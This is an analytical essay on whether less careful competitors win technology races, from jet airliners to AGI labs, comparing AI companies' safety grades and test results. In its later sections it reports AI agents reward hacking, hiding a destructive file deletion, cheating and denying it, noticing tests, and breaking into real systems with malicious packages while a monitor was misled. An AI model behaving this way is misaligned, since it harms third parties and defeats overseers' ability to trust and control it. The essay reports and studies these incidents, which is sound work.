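Exactly a year after the Comet's first passenger flight, one broke up in a storm near Calcutta, killing all 43 people on board. In January 1954 another broke up in clear weather off the Italian island of Elba, killing 35. The airline stopped its Comet flights while engineers looked for the cause. They didn't find it, but made dozens of changes to cover every cause they could think of, and flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet broke up near Naples, killing 21.

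Investigators then put an entire Comet into a tank of water and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure to simulate climbing and descending. After the equivalent of about 3,000 flights, the cabin split open at the corner of a window. Repeated stretching had cracked the metal, a process called fatigue. The aircraft lost off Elba had made about 1,300 flights, and the one lost near Naples about 900.

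De Havilland had designed the Comet's cabin to withstand more pressure than British rules required. In 1953 it tested a section of cabin for fatigue, and the section survived about 18,000 cycles of pressure. But engineers had earlier overloaded that same section to check its strength. The overload had stretched the metal around the windows, which made it last much longer than the metal in an ordinary Comet, so the fatigue test made the plane seem safer than it was.

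The official inquiry did not find de Havilland negligent. The company's chief test pilot, John Cunningham, later said that American manufacturers had privately admitted the same thing could have happened to them. So by the standards of 1952, the Comet's makers were adventurous rather than careless. The decision to resume flights in March 1954 is harder to defend, because the airline and the authorities knew that a Comet had broken up in good weather but still didn't know why.

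The Comet did not carry passengers again until 1958, when de Havilland introduced a redesigned version. It began the first transatlantic jet service that October, three weeks before Boeing's 707 entered service, but being first again didn't help de Havilland much. The 707 carried far more passengers, and Boeing sold more than 800, while de Havilland built only 114 Comets of all kinds.

De Havilland lost a lead of more than six years because of the accidents, but greater care was only part of why Boeing won. Boeing had already chosen the basic design that made the 707 so large and economical when it flew its prototype in July 1954, before investigators had finished explaining the crashes. It could then use what the British learned about fatigue before the 707 carried any passengers. Boeing also had a big home market and orders from the American air force for a related tanker. Arriving later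 was not enough by itself. The Soviet Tupolev Tu-104 entered service in 1956 and for two years was the only jet airliner flying passengers, but few airlines outside the Soviet Union ever bought it.

### Supersonic airliners

The Soviet Union also built the first supersonic airliner to fly. The Tupolev Tu-144 took off on 31 December 1968, two months before the British and French flew Concorde. The prototype was far from a finished airliner, and Tupolev redesigned much of the aircraft before production.

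In June 1973 a production Tu-144 broke up during a display at the Paris Air Show, killing all six crew and eight people on the ground. Investigators never publicly settled the cause. The Tu-144 began carrying mail in December 1975 but didn't carry passengers until November 1977, almost two years after Concorde. In May 1978 a newer version caught fire on a test flight and crash-landed, killing two of the crew. Passenger service ended within days, after about 55 flights. Concorde flew passengers until 2003 and had one fatal crash, in 2000.

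The Tu-144, the less careful project, flew before Concorde, but Concorde carried passengers first and stayed in service longer. Concorde had been tested more thoroughly, with more than 5,000 hours of test flights before it entered service.

Even Concorde's success was only technical. Airlines bought just 14, and the British and French governments never recovered what they had spent on developing it. An American competitor, the Boeing 2707, never flew because Congress stopped paying for it in 1971. Boeing sold large numbers of its slower 747 instead. The loser of a race can be better off than the winner, provided the winner's success doesn't harm the loser.

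### Driverless cars

Waymo, which began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, was first to demonstrate a driverless car and has so far had the most lasting success. In 2015 it sent a blind man through Austin, Texas, alone in a car with no steering wheel. Two years later it began testing cars on public roads in Arizona with nobody in the driver's seat.

Uber was trying to catch up. In the autumn of 2017 it reduced the number of people supervising each test car from two to one. On 18 March 2018, one of its cars killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators found that the car's sensors had detected her more than five seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her because Uber had not designed it to account for people crossing the road outside a crosswalk. Uber had switched off the car's built-in emergency braking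 while its own system was driving, and the supervisor was looking at her phone.

Each of these shortcuts had probably saved Uber some money or trouble. The crash stopped its road tests for nine months. In December 2020, Uber handed its self-driving division to another company, Aurora, and invested $400 million in Aurora as part of the deal.

Cruise, owned by General Motors, was closer to Waymo. In June 2022 it became the first company that California allowed to charge for driverless rides, 14 months before Waymo got the same permission in San Francisco. On 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her trapped underneath, dragging her about 20 feet.

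California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later. Regulators objected to the dragging and said Cruise had not told them about it. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and its chief executive resigned. General Motors gave up on robotaxis in December 2024, after spending more than $10 billion. It blamed the cost and the competition, so the accident wasn't the only reason, but Cruise had lost a year while Waymo expanded.

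By September 2026 Waymo was operating in 14 cities (Compton 2026, *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities*). State figures show that it gave more than 1.5 million driverless rides in California that month, or about 51,000 a day (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). Nearly half the miles its cars drove had no passenger on board, so Waymo may not have a profitable business yet, but people use its service every day.

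Waymo moved more slowly and carefully than Uber, but it had also started years earlier, had better technology and belonged to one of the richest companies in the world. As in the model by Armstrong and colleagues, the leader could take precautions, while a competitor that was behind took the risks. The race therefore doesn't show what would have happened if a careless company had started with Waymo's advantages.

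### Covid-19 vaccines

Russia approved its Sputnik V vaccine on 11 August 2020, 55 days after human trials began, as *The Fast Approval and Slow Rollout of Sputnik V* recounts. Researchers had given it to a few dozen volunteers, enough to look for an immune response and common side effects, but far too few to show whether it prevented Covid-19. The large trial needed to test that did not start until 7 September.

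The next day, the chief executives of nine Western drug companies promised to ask for approval only after a large trial had shown that their vaccines were safe and effective. The companies were racing one another as well as Russia, and the first to finish could expect enormous sales. But they gave up little by promising to wait, because American and European regulators were going to insist on large trials anyway. A common rule like this can keep competitors from pushing one another to cut corners.

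Pfizer and BioNTech announced on 9 November that their vaccine was more than 90% effective. Two days later, Sputnik V's developers announced a figure of 92%. *The Coming of Age of Nucleic Acid Vaccines during COVID-19* describes how the timing and the lack of a published trial plan made many scientists suspicious. Interim results published in a journal in February 2021 showed an efficacy of 91.6%, so the risk Russia took in August seems to have turned out well medically. But nobody could have known that at the time, and a vaccine that had failed its trial could have left millions of people thinking they were protected.

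Russia gained very little time by approving its vaccine before finishing the large trial. Britain approved the Pfizer vaccine on 2 December 2020, almost four months after Russia had approved Sputnik V. Yet Moscow opened its vaccination clinics to teachers, doctors and social workers only on 5 December, three days before Britain began its campaign. Russia still had to manufacture the vaccine, which required two different doses, while it ran the large trial.

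The early approval probably hurt the vaccine's reputation more than it helped. Countries ordered a billion doses within days, but in one poll only 34% of Russians said they were willing to take it. Neither the World Health Organization nor the European Union's regulator approved it in the years that followed. Politics played some part, as did questions about the vaccine's factories and data. Pfizer's vaccine became one of the most widely used in the world.

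### Who paid for the accidents?

In two of these industries, the authorities penalised the company responsible and left its rivals free to get ahead. Arizona suspended Uber's tests and California suspended Cruise's, but Waymo kept going in both states. The Comet's grounding did not stop Boeing from building the 707.

When heart transplant patients died at hospitals that had hurried into the field, a moratorium and bad publicity affected all transplant surgeons, including Shumway. He could continue because his hospital ignored the moratorium and he still had research money. Restrictions on gene splicing came before any accident and covered everyone who worked with natural DNA, careful or not.

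The difference seems to depend on how easily outsiders can tell competitors apart. Regulators could see whose car had dragged a pedestrian. In 1970, it was harder to tell whether heart transplants were failing because some surgeons were unprepared or because the operation was a bad idea. After an AI accident, a government would have to judge whether one company had been reckless or any company's model might have done the same.

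How much an accident slows a project also depends on who gets hurt. Airlines and patients had their own reasons to avoid a product that killed its users. But Elaine Herzberg was not Uber's customer, and it took investigators and regulators to make the company face consequences for her death. When the victims had no power over a project, as in the villages downstream of the Soviet plutonium plant, accidents did little to slow it.

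### First to demonstrate and first to last

The table adds the atomic bomb and the Moon landing to the six races above. Its last column shows how much time taking fewer precautions seems to have saved in reaching the first demonstration.

| Race | First to demonstrate | First to succeed lastingly | Time gained by taking fewer precautions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic bomb | United States, 1945 | United States | None that decided the race |
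| Moon landing | United States, 1969 | United States, with six landings by 1972 | None; the Soviet Union tested less and lost |
| Heart transplant | Barnard, 1967 | Stanford, with Barnard's hospital and two others, from the 1970s | Perhaps 34 days |
| Insulin from bacteria | Genentech, 1978 | Genentech and Eli Lilly, from 1983 | None; a different design avoided the delay |
| Jet airliner | De Havilland, 1949 | Boeing, from 1958 | Unclear; de Havilland met the standards of its day |
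| Supersonic airliner | Tupolev, 1968 | Concorde, 1976–2003, at a loss | Perhaps two months, for the first flight only |
| Driverless car | Waymo, 2015 | Waymo, so far | None that lasted; Cruise charged for rides in San Francisco first |
| Covid-19 vaccine | Russia, by approval, in August 2020 | Pfizer and BioNTech, from December 2020 | Almost four months on paper, three days in practice |

A less careful competitor arguably gave the first demonstration in three of the eight races: heart transplants, supersonic airliners and Covid-19 vaccines. It was never more than four months ahead, and each time a more careful competitor was more successful in the end. This gives some support for the selection effect, but only for the first demonstration.

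The count depends on the choice of finish line. The careful competitor would have won both the vaccine and airliner races if the finish lines had been the first vaccine to pass a large trial and the first supersonic airliner to carry passengers. Barnard's win was also partly luck, since Shumway could have operated first if he had found a donor in October. Judgments of lasting success also depend partly on hindsight. If Pfizer's trial had failed, people might now describe Sputnik V as the bold choice that ended the pandemic.

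### Would second place be worth anything?

The Comet's failures killed 99 people, but other manufacturers could learn from them, which helped Boeing sell the 707. Shumway could improve heart transplants because deaths at other hospitals did not harm his own patients. Being second was valuable in these races because competitors could survive the leader's first mistake.

The mistakes were also visible. Divers recovered much of the Comet from the sea off Elba, and investigators could repeat its failure in a tank. When a patient died, surgeons knew something had gone wrong, even if they disagreed about what. Cruise's accident became a problem for the company partly because it was on video. A fault in an AGI could be much harder to see. Yudkowsky's smile-seeking AI would pass all its early tests, much as the misleading section of Comet cabin passed its fatigue test.

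Whether the pattern holds for AGI therefore depends mainly on takeoff. If Yudkowsky was right about a hard takeoff, the first demonstration and the lasting success are the same event, and second place may be worth nothing. Even a lead of 34 days could then be decisive, although it made little difference in the history of heart surgery. If Hanson was right and several projects stay close together, an AGI that failed badly might damage one company and the others might learn from it, provided the failure didn't harm everyone.

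The pattern is more likely to hold for the systems that come before AGI, because people can still notice and survive their accidents. When OpenAI's models escaped in July 2026, the company and its competitors could all learn from it. But the penalty has been light so far. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks, while Uber stopped its road tests for nine months after its crash and the Comet was grounded for four years after its failures. A careful rival could have overtaken OpenAI during the pause only if it was less than two weeks behind.

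## Who is ahead now, and how careful are they?

The strongest public AI models in December 2026 are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 family. Their order depends on the test and can change with each release. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, has reports dated 10 to 18 November on five models from OpenAI and Google alone.

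Unreleased models matter more for the race than released ones, but outsiders know little about them. On 5 December, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the encryption that protects the internet. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), both companies made their discoveries in recent months while testing unreleased models. This suggests that neither is far ahead of the other, at least in this field, but the companies didn't say when they made each discovery.

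Meta and SpaceXAI also have a great deal of computing power, and SpaceX has the world's largest AI data centre, Colossus 2 in Tennessee. But both companies' public models are behind those of the three leaders.

### How far behind is China?

Chinese developers are further behind in computing power than in the quality of their models. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated for Epoch AI that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2. They counted the cooling units on its buildings in satellite images to work out how much electricity the computers could use, then used Huawei's chip sales to estimate which chips filled the buildings.

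Horinger's estimated computing capacity is equivalent to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000. That range is 3% to 12% of Colossus 2's capacity, if the estimate for Colossus 2 is right. Cottier and Bye found only two other Chinese sites likely to match or slightly exceed Horinger.

Estimates for the two countries as a whole show a smaller gap. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates that America has about nine times as much AI computing power as China, and Dan Wang puts the ratio at about seven to one in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*. But *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) multiplies the number of chips by their performance and concludes that Huawei will produce only about a 25th as much computing power as Nvidia. China's total is higher than this ratio suggests partly because its companies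 also use Nvidia chips.

Wang estimates that the leading American companies are six to nine months ahead of their Chinese competitors. This is longer than the four months that Epoch AI measured between open and closed models in early 2026, but still surprisingly short given how much more hardware the American companies have. Followers can learn from the leaders' models. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, describes how Chinese companies have also smuggled Nvidia chips and rented them in other countries. In November 2026, the American government and AI companies took steps against all three practices. If they succeed, the gap may grow.

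More computing power also speeds up research, though not in proportion. Parrack estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much computing power as a Chinese counterpart, which might make its research 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, a company would need roughly four times as much computing power to double its research speed.

### What do the standings imply about who will be first?

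The bell-curve model used earlier for safety delays also gives rough odds for a lead of a few months. Suppose one American and one Chinese company have finishing times with a standard deviation of two years each and a correlation of 0.9. If the American company is six months ahead on average, the Chinese company still builds AGI first 29% of the time. If the lead is nine months, that falls to 20%.

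These odds are probably too favourable to China. A Chinese winner would have to beat three American leaders, and the model doesn't include their advantage in computing power. Epoch AI's researchers don't expect that advantage to disappear soon. Cottier and Bye project that Horinger will remain far behind Colossus 2 until at least 2028, and Somala and Bye think Huawei is unlikely to catch up with Nvidia by 2030.

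Theft could change the odds much faster. Parrack warns that a country that stole an American model's weights could close much or all of the gap overnight, and that American companies are not on track to protect their models from theft by a state. A country with less hardware would still run fewer copies of the stolen model and do slower research afterwards.

The public evidence doesn't justify a strong favourite among the three American leaders. If they are level and nobody else can win, each has a one-in-three chance. Meta and SpaceXAI have enough hardware to reduce those chances somewhat. New companies seem unlikely to reduce them soon, based on FutureSearch's forecasts.

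Who is ahead also depends on when the race ends. If it ends when the AI takes over AI research, as Yudkowsky thought, a company could reach that point with an unreleased model that no public ranking includes.

### Grading the companies

The broadest comparison of the companies' precautions is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute is a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the summer 2026 edition, it collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June, from public documents and a survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then graded each company on 37 indicators in six areas. They judged the companies against absolute standards, could weigh the indicators as they liked, and had their grades averaged:

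| Company | Overall | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | D- | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
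| SpaceXAI (listed as xAI) | F | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The three leaders in capability are also the top three in the index. Google DeepMind, in third place, scores 2.01 and Meta, in fourth, scores 1.32, on a scale where a C is worth 2 and a D is worth 1. This is the widest gap between neighbours in the ranking. The category most relevant to AGI is existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI far more capable than today's. The three leaders also do better than the others in this category, but none gets more than a D+.

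The experts' comments help explain the grades. They found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at SpaceXAI, and no procedure linking worrying test results to release decisions. It was unclear who at Google DeepMind, apart from the executives, could stop a release. OpenAI's leaders could overrule the company's safety advisers. All four top companies had also weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models became too dangerous.

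This ranking rewards companies for publishing documents and setting up procedures, because 18 of its 37 indicators are about information sharing, safety frameworks and governance. A company that took precautions in private would get little credit. None of the three Chinese companies had published a full safety framework, and the experts thought the ratings of Z.ai and Alibaba mostly reflected Chinese regulation.

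Nine indicators concern current harms, some of which have little to do with AGI. The experts also criticised Anthropic for its military work, which may be a good reason to lower its grade but doesn't show how it would handle a dangerous new model. And they didn't grade the length of each company's safety delay, which the selection effect depends on. The difference between a C+ and an F might be a year of extra work or only a few weeks.

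### How often do the models cheat?

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for security and safety, launched its tracker in December 2026. One of its 17 tests measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without properly doing the job. Each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and Gray Swan runs each variant five times (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one example, an agent that had to free up space in shared file storage deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and did not report it.

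GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, the lowest rate of the 20 models. The seven models that cheated least all came from OpenAI and Anthropic. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives a rate of 4.1% for both Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Open models from Nvidia, Z.ai and Moonshot were among those that cheated most, but two closed models, SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7 (50.9%) and Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash (62.8%), cheated even more often.

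A model can behave well without the project behind it being careful. Google DeepMind's Gemini 4 Neon cheated 8.0% of the time, about an eighth as often as the company's Gemini 3.8 Flash. The company may have become a little more careful between the two, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Another of its new models, Gemini 4 Hydrogen, cheated 18.6% of the time.

Companies also have a commercial reason to stop their agents from cheating, because customers don't want an assistant that deletes other people's files. A project could train its models to behave well for this reason and still launch an AGI without adequate tests. Another might handle a badly behaved model carefully by keeping it isolated and not releasing it.

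Results also vary with the task. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) put GPT-6 Astra, an earlier model than the one Gray Swan tested, through simulated cybersecurity exercises with its safeguards switched off. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports that the model attacked targets outside the exercise more often than two previous OpenAI models had. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) describes an AISI test from July in which five leading models all cheated on cybersecurity tasks, and most would not admit it when asked.

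A low rate may also mean that a model has recognised the test. FORSMILE reports that OpenAI found each generation of its models recognised tests more often, and AIAIAI.FYI's *AI safety* adds that models change their answers when they recognise a test. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that they don't end up in training data, but this doesn't stop a model from noticing that a situation looks artificial. The most capable models are probably the best at noticing, which could make the leaders' models look better behaved than they are.

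### Are the leaders more careful than their rivals?

Five companies have both a grade from the Future of Life Institute and a known result on Gray Swan's cheating test:

| Company | Public models | Place in the safety index | Cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Leading group | 1st of 9 | 4.1% (Claude Fable 5.2) |
| OpenAI | Leading group | 2nd | 0.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| Google DeepMind | Leading group | 3rd | 8.0% (Gemini 4 Neon) to 62.8% (Gemini 3.8 Flash) |
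| Z.ai | Months behind | 5th | High, but below 50.9% |
| SpaceXAI | Behind the leading group | 7th | 50.9% (Grok 4.7) |

On this evidence, the leaders are more careful than the companies behind them. The three leaders hold the top three places in the index, which would have a 1 in 84 chance of happening if the nine companies were ranked at random. Gray Swan's results fit this pattern for OpenAI and Anthropic, but Google DeepMind's models are spread over almost the whole range.

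This is the opposite of what a strong selection effect would produce. If skipping precautions made companies much faster, careless ones should have moved to the front by now. But nine companies is a small sample, and they are not independent cases. Three of them are Chinese and share a government and a shortage of chips. Mistral is much smaller than Google and would probably be behind however many precautions it took.

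The leaders may also be careful because they are ahead. After its models broke into outside systems during tests, Anthropic searched 481 million records of its models' work and had Claude review 9.2 million of them. Few companies could afford to do that. The leaders also have the models that most need testing, and more journalists and officials watch them. A company with a lead can also take precautions without falling behind, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

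Money can't be the whole explanation, though. What a company's leaders want evidently matters too. SpaceXAI and Meta can probably afford a safety team as easily as Anthropic can, yet SpaceXAI has an F and Meta a D+. Rankings can also change quickly without any obvious change in a company's resources. Between the winter 2025 and summer 2026 editions, Meta rose from sixth place to fourth and SpaceXAI fell from fourth to seventh.

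A lead brings pressure as well as money. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to sell shares to the public at valuations of several trillion dollars, and that they need steadily better models to justify those prices. Investors who pay that much for a leading company will not want it to fall behind.

The comparison is also little help in judging whether the leaders are careful enough. In the earlier example with five contenders, the careful ones accepted a one-year safety delay. The top three in the index probably don't meet that standard. The experts gave the best of them a C+, and none of them is known to have accepted a delay that long. Parrack estimates that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have delayed OpenAI by weeks to months, and much of that delay followed accidents.

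### Break-ins during security tests

Anthropic has the best grade in the index, but it has still fallen well short at times, according to its own investigations. In September 2026, it published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems. All four happened during exercises in which a model had to retrieve a hidden piece of data from a fictional target. The models were told they had no internet access, but they did because an outside partner had misconfigured the exercises.

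The worst incident involved Claude Mythos 5. It needed an account on PyPI, the public library from which most Python programmers install software. It first looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number, then found a free email service that PyPI had not blocked. It uploaded three versions of a malicious program, which 15 systems installed. One of those systems leaked login details, and Mythos 5 used them to get into a real security company's database.

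During the incidents, the model's written reasoning repeatedly described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements as evidence of an honest mistake and described the incidents mainly as operational failures. It later restarted the model from various points in the record, adding clearer signs that the systems were real. The model acknowledged more often that it might do harm but kept attacking, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic concluded that the model was reckless and that its reasoning was biased towards whatever allowed it to continue.

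Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed the risk of misbehaviour this serious. In a later simulation of a similar exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. One of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which checks a model's reasoning for signs of sabotage or recklessness, would still have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the talk of a simulation misled the monitor too. Anthropic's live blocking monitors reliably caught such behaviour.

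A separate case shows the wrong configuration was only part of the problem. AISI deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access for a similar exercise. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the exercise in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. In both cases, the safeguards Anthropic puts on its public models were switched off. Anthropic accepts in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that the incidents reflected failures of security as well as alignment.

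OpenAI's record of agent misbehaviour is longer. Besides the Hugging Face incident, its agents took over a German wiki and used it as a message board, and got into a private part of Australia's Medicare statistics service. Parrack reports that OpenAI has notified more than 100 organisations about misbehaving agents.

Counting incidents is a poor way to rank companies, however, because a company that never searched for them would have a clean record. Anthropic missed one of its four break-ins when it first searched about 141,000 records, and found it only after looking again. SpaceXAI and DeepSeek may have had fewer incidents than the leaders, or they may have looked less hard.

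### Missing safeguards inside the companies

The first AGI will exist inside a company before anyone outside can use it, so precautions that begin at release may come too late. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, researchers at the think tank GovAI, warned about this at a briefing in Washington on 29 September 2026. *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026) reports that Chan said models inside the companies "haven't necessarily gone through a bunch of safety testing" and that companies often had not put internal safeguards in place. He thought this might have contributed to some of the recent incidents, but he didn't name one.

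Both leading companies have acknowledged part of the problem. OpenAI said it had intentionally left safeguards off during the test in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, and its monitoring failed to flag what they were doing. Switching safeguards off can be reasonable, because a company can't measure how dangerous a model is if a filter blocks every dangerous action. But the test environment then has to keep the model contained, and at both companies it didn't.

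Chan also doubted that the tests companies publish before a release represent how they have used the model. If Chan is right, a grade based on published tests would be least reliable for the models closest to AGI. The experts behind the safety index recommended that OpenAI assess the risks of internal use before its staff start using a new model widely, rather than afterwards.

Outside auditors could provide some of the missing evidence. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the White House has given developers of the most advanced models until 31 December 2026 to hire external safety auditors. Mills notes that some people distrust the existing evaluators because they have close ties to the industry and share funders with it. An auditor would also need access to unreleased models and enough time to find what the companies' own tests have missed.

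## Have the companies founded on safety stayed careful while competing?

The founders of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all worried early on that advanced AI could be catastrophic, and they set out to build it anyway. Much of their reasoning was that if somebody careless may build AGI, somebody careful should build it first. This idea is older than all three companies and was originally the plan of the Singularity Institute, which never came close to building an AGI.

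### "Someone" is us

Yudkowsky and two backers, Brian and Sabine Atkins, founded the institute in July 2000. At first they wanted to hurry because they assumed that a machine more intelligent than people would also be more moral. By about 2003 Yudkowsky had dropped that assumption, and he wanted to move fast to keep others from building an AI with the wrong goals. In a video that was online by 2011, he said that the world would get a Friendly AI only if somebody built one, and that "'someone' is us."

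The institute retreated from this plan gradually. Its 2013 bylaws mentioned building such an AI only "as necessary", and Muehlhauser, who helped draft them, hoped it wouldn't be necessary. Around 2015 Yudkowsky turned to a smaller goal, an AI that would perform one limited task to keep the world safe from other AIs. In 2020 the institute, by then called MIRI, acknowledged that its main line of research had largely failed. Since 2024 it has put most of its effort into arguing for an international halt.

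MIRI gave up the plan mainly because alignment turned out to be so hard. The cryptographer Wei Dai, who had opposed the plan since 2004, argued in 2025 that it would have been a bad plan even if alignment had been easy. A small team would have had to settle disputed ethical questions by itself and build the answers into a machine. It would probably have overlooked dangers it didn't know how to look for. Its members could have ended up with enormous power, and would have exposed everyone to a risk most people had never accepted. They might also have sped up the race by joining it.

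Dai drew a comparison with his own field, cryptography, where researchers publish proofs that their systems are secure and the whole profession then tries to break them. Some systems still fail years later because a proof rested on a false assumption. A small team working quickly and in secret would have had no such check. Dai thinks the world was lucky that the institute's designs weren't closer to working.

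One reply granted most of these problems but argued that any builder would face them. An international project run by governments would also have to choose the AI's values and would also miss some dangers, and if it waited for the world's consent, somebody else would go ahead. The same reply doubted that the institute had sped up the race by trying to build an AI, since nobody saw it as a serious competitor. The institute's publicity may have done more to speed up the race. By one account, Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, first encountered the idea of AGI in a talk Yudkowsky gave in 2000, and Yudkowsky later introduced DeepMind's founders to Peter Thiel, who became an early investor.

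Another reply defended the plan only for a team whose alignment method had survived thorough checking. It argued that nobody should build AGI, but that if somebody was going to do it anyway, it might be right for such a team to go first. It said a team without such a method shouldn't build at all. The companies that took up the idea dropped this condition by starting to build while they were still looking for a method.

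### A new company for every careless rival

Legg, Demis Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010. The following year Legg called AI his "number 1 risk for this century", just ahead of an engineered disease. When Google bought the company in 2014, the founders asked for an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. They later spent years negotiating for more independence from Google, but the talks ended in 2021 without success.

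OpenAI began as a response to that purchase. In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that almost certainly no one could stop humanity from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought, "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". They launched OpenAI that December as a nonprofit. By 2019 it needed so much money for computers that it had created a for-profit arm and taken a billion dollars from Microsoft.

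Dario Amodei led research at OpenAI until he and several colleagues left and, in 2021, founded Anthropic. His stated reason for competing is subtler than Altman's. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he writes that the company's purpose was to show that responsible practices are possible and to make other companies want to copy them, which he calls a "race to the top". He says it was never to build safe AI before others could build unsafe AI. For some years this seemed to allow Anthropic to stay just behind the leaders. *Pacing the Frontier is not the actual goal for AI labs* (rahulxyz, 2026), a sceptical forum post, quotes an early podcast in which Amodei said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building much bigger models than others were.

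Anthropic stayed careful at least once at commercial expense. It had a working version of Claude in 2022 but chose not to release it, partly to avoid setting off a race. OpenAI set one off anyway by releasing ChatGPT that November. By March 2024 Anthropic was advertising a model that beat OpenAI's best on standard tests.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, left in 2024 to start Safe Superintelligence. He and his partners promised that their first product would be a safe superintelligence, so that they could "scale in peace", away from commercial pressure. The company has stayed out of the product race so far, but also seems to be years behind the leaders. Musk, who had left OpenAI in 2018, started xAI in 2023 and also presented it as a safer alternative, but the experts behind the Future of Life Institute's safety index now give xAI an F.

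Most of these founders thought that existing companies couldn't be trusted to build AGI, and several had helped to create the company they distrusted. This belief tends to increase the number of competitors, because it gives people who consider themselves more careful than the leaders a reason to start another project without giving the less careful ones a reason to stop.

### Does a careful competitor make the race safer?

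Suppose two equally fast companies are racing, and whichever wins has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe. Then a third company joins that is just as fast, but whose AGI would carry only a 10% risk. Each company now has a one-in-three chance of winning, so the overall risk falls to about 23%.

If the other two copy some of the newcomer's precautions and their own risk falls to 20%, the overall risk is only 17%. But the extra competition might instead make them less careful. If their risk rises to 35% and the newcomer lets its own rise to 20%, the overall risk is back at 30%, so the newcomer's entry has not reduced it. These numbers are invented, but the dispute about Anthropic is largely about which case is closer to the truth.

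Amodei thinks recruiting leads other companies to copy Anthropic's responsible practices. Anthropic has recruited thousands of candidates, and many chose it because of one of these practices. He asks those who accept to tell the companies they turned down about that practice. After a few have done so, he writes, the other companies nearly always become much more interested in the practice. Customers and journalists sometimes have a similar effect.

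The timing of the companies' safety policies fits his account. Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which tied stronger safeguards to more capable models, in September 2023. OpenAI published a similar framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind in May 2024. Governments and outside researchers were also asking for such policies, so Anthropic doesn't deserve all the credit.

A careful company at the frontier can also study the most capable models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei argues that slowing down in 2023 would have achieved little, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well. He says that using them to study alignment would have been like doing experiments on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". This is a good argument for giving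 safety researchers access to frontier models, but their employer wouldn't need to build the models if other companies or a government gave them access.

*A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) argues that Anthropic has made the race much faster. In Zarkesh's view, Anthropic pushed the frontier forward itself, Chinese companies trained their models on Claude's answers, and OpenAI and Google were given more reason to concentrate on recursive self-improvement. The letter, dated 26 November, accepts that the founders were sincere and that Anthropic has set valuable precedents. Shaya Zarkesh joined the company in October 2024, came to lead a team that built its research infrastructure, and left in the late summer of 2026, no longer confident that the world was better off with Anthropic in it.

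Zarkesh also describes how the strategy distorts judgment. Anthropic justifies its speed partly by its distrust of whoever would otherwise lead, so thinking better of its rivals would weaken its case for racing. Employees who see themselves as altruists have a similar reason not to consider that their work might be harmful. Zarkesh noticed the full extent of this bias only after leaving. Zarkesh also found that any decision that might let Anthropic fall behind needed a very strong justification.

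Amodei concedes part of this. He writes that a race to the top works better for the leading company but that "being ahead also accelerates the field", and that Anthropic has made many mistakes in handling the tension. Neither he nor Zarkesh tries to measure how much Anthropic has sped up AI progress, though that measurement would settle most of the argument. Zarkesh's account of motives is more persuasive because it describes something an employee could observe. It would apply equally to OpenAI, whose founders once needed to distrust Google.

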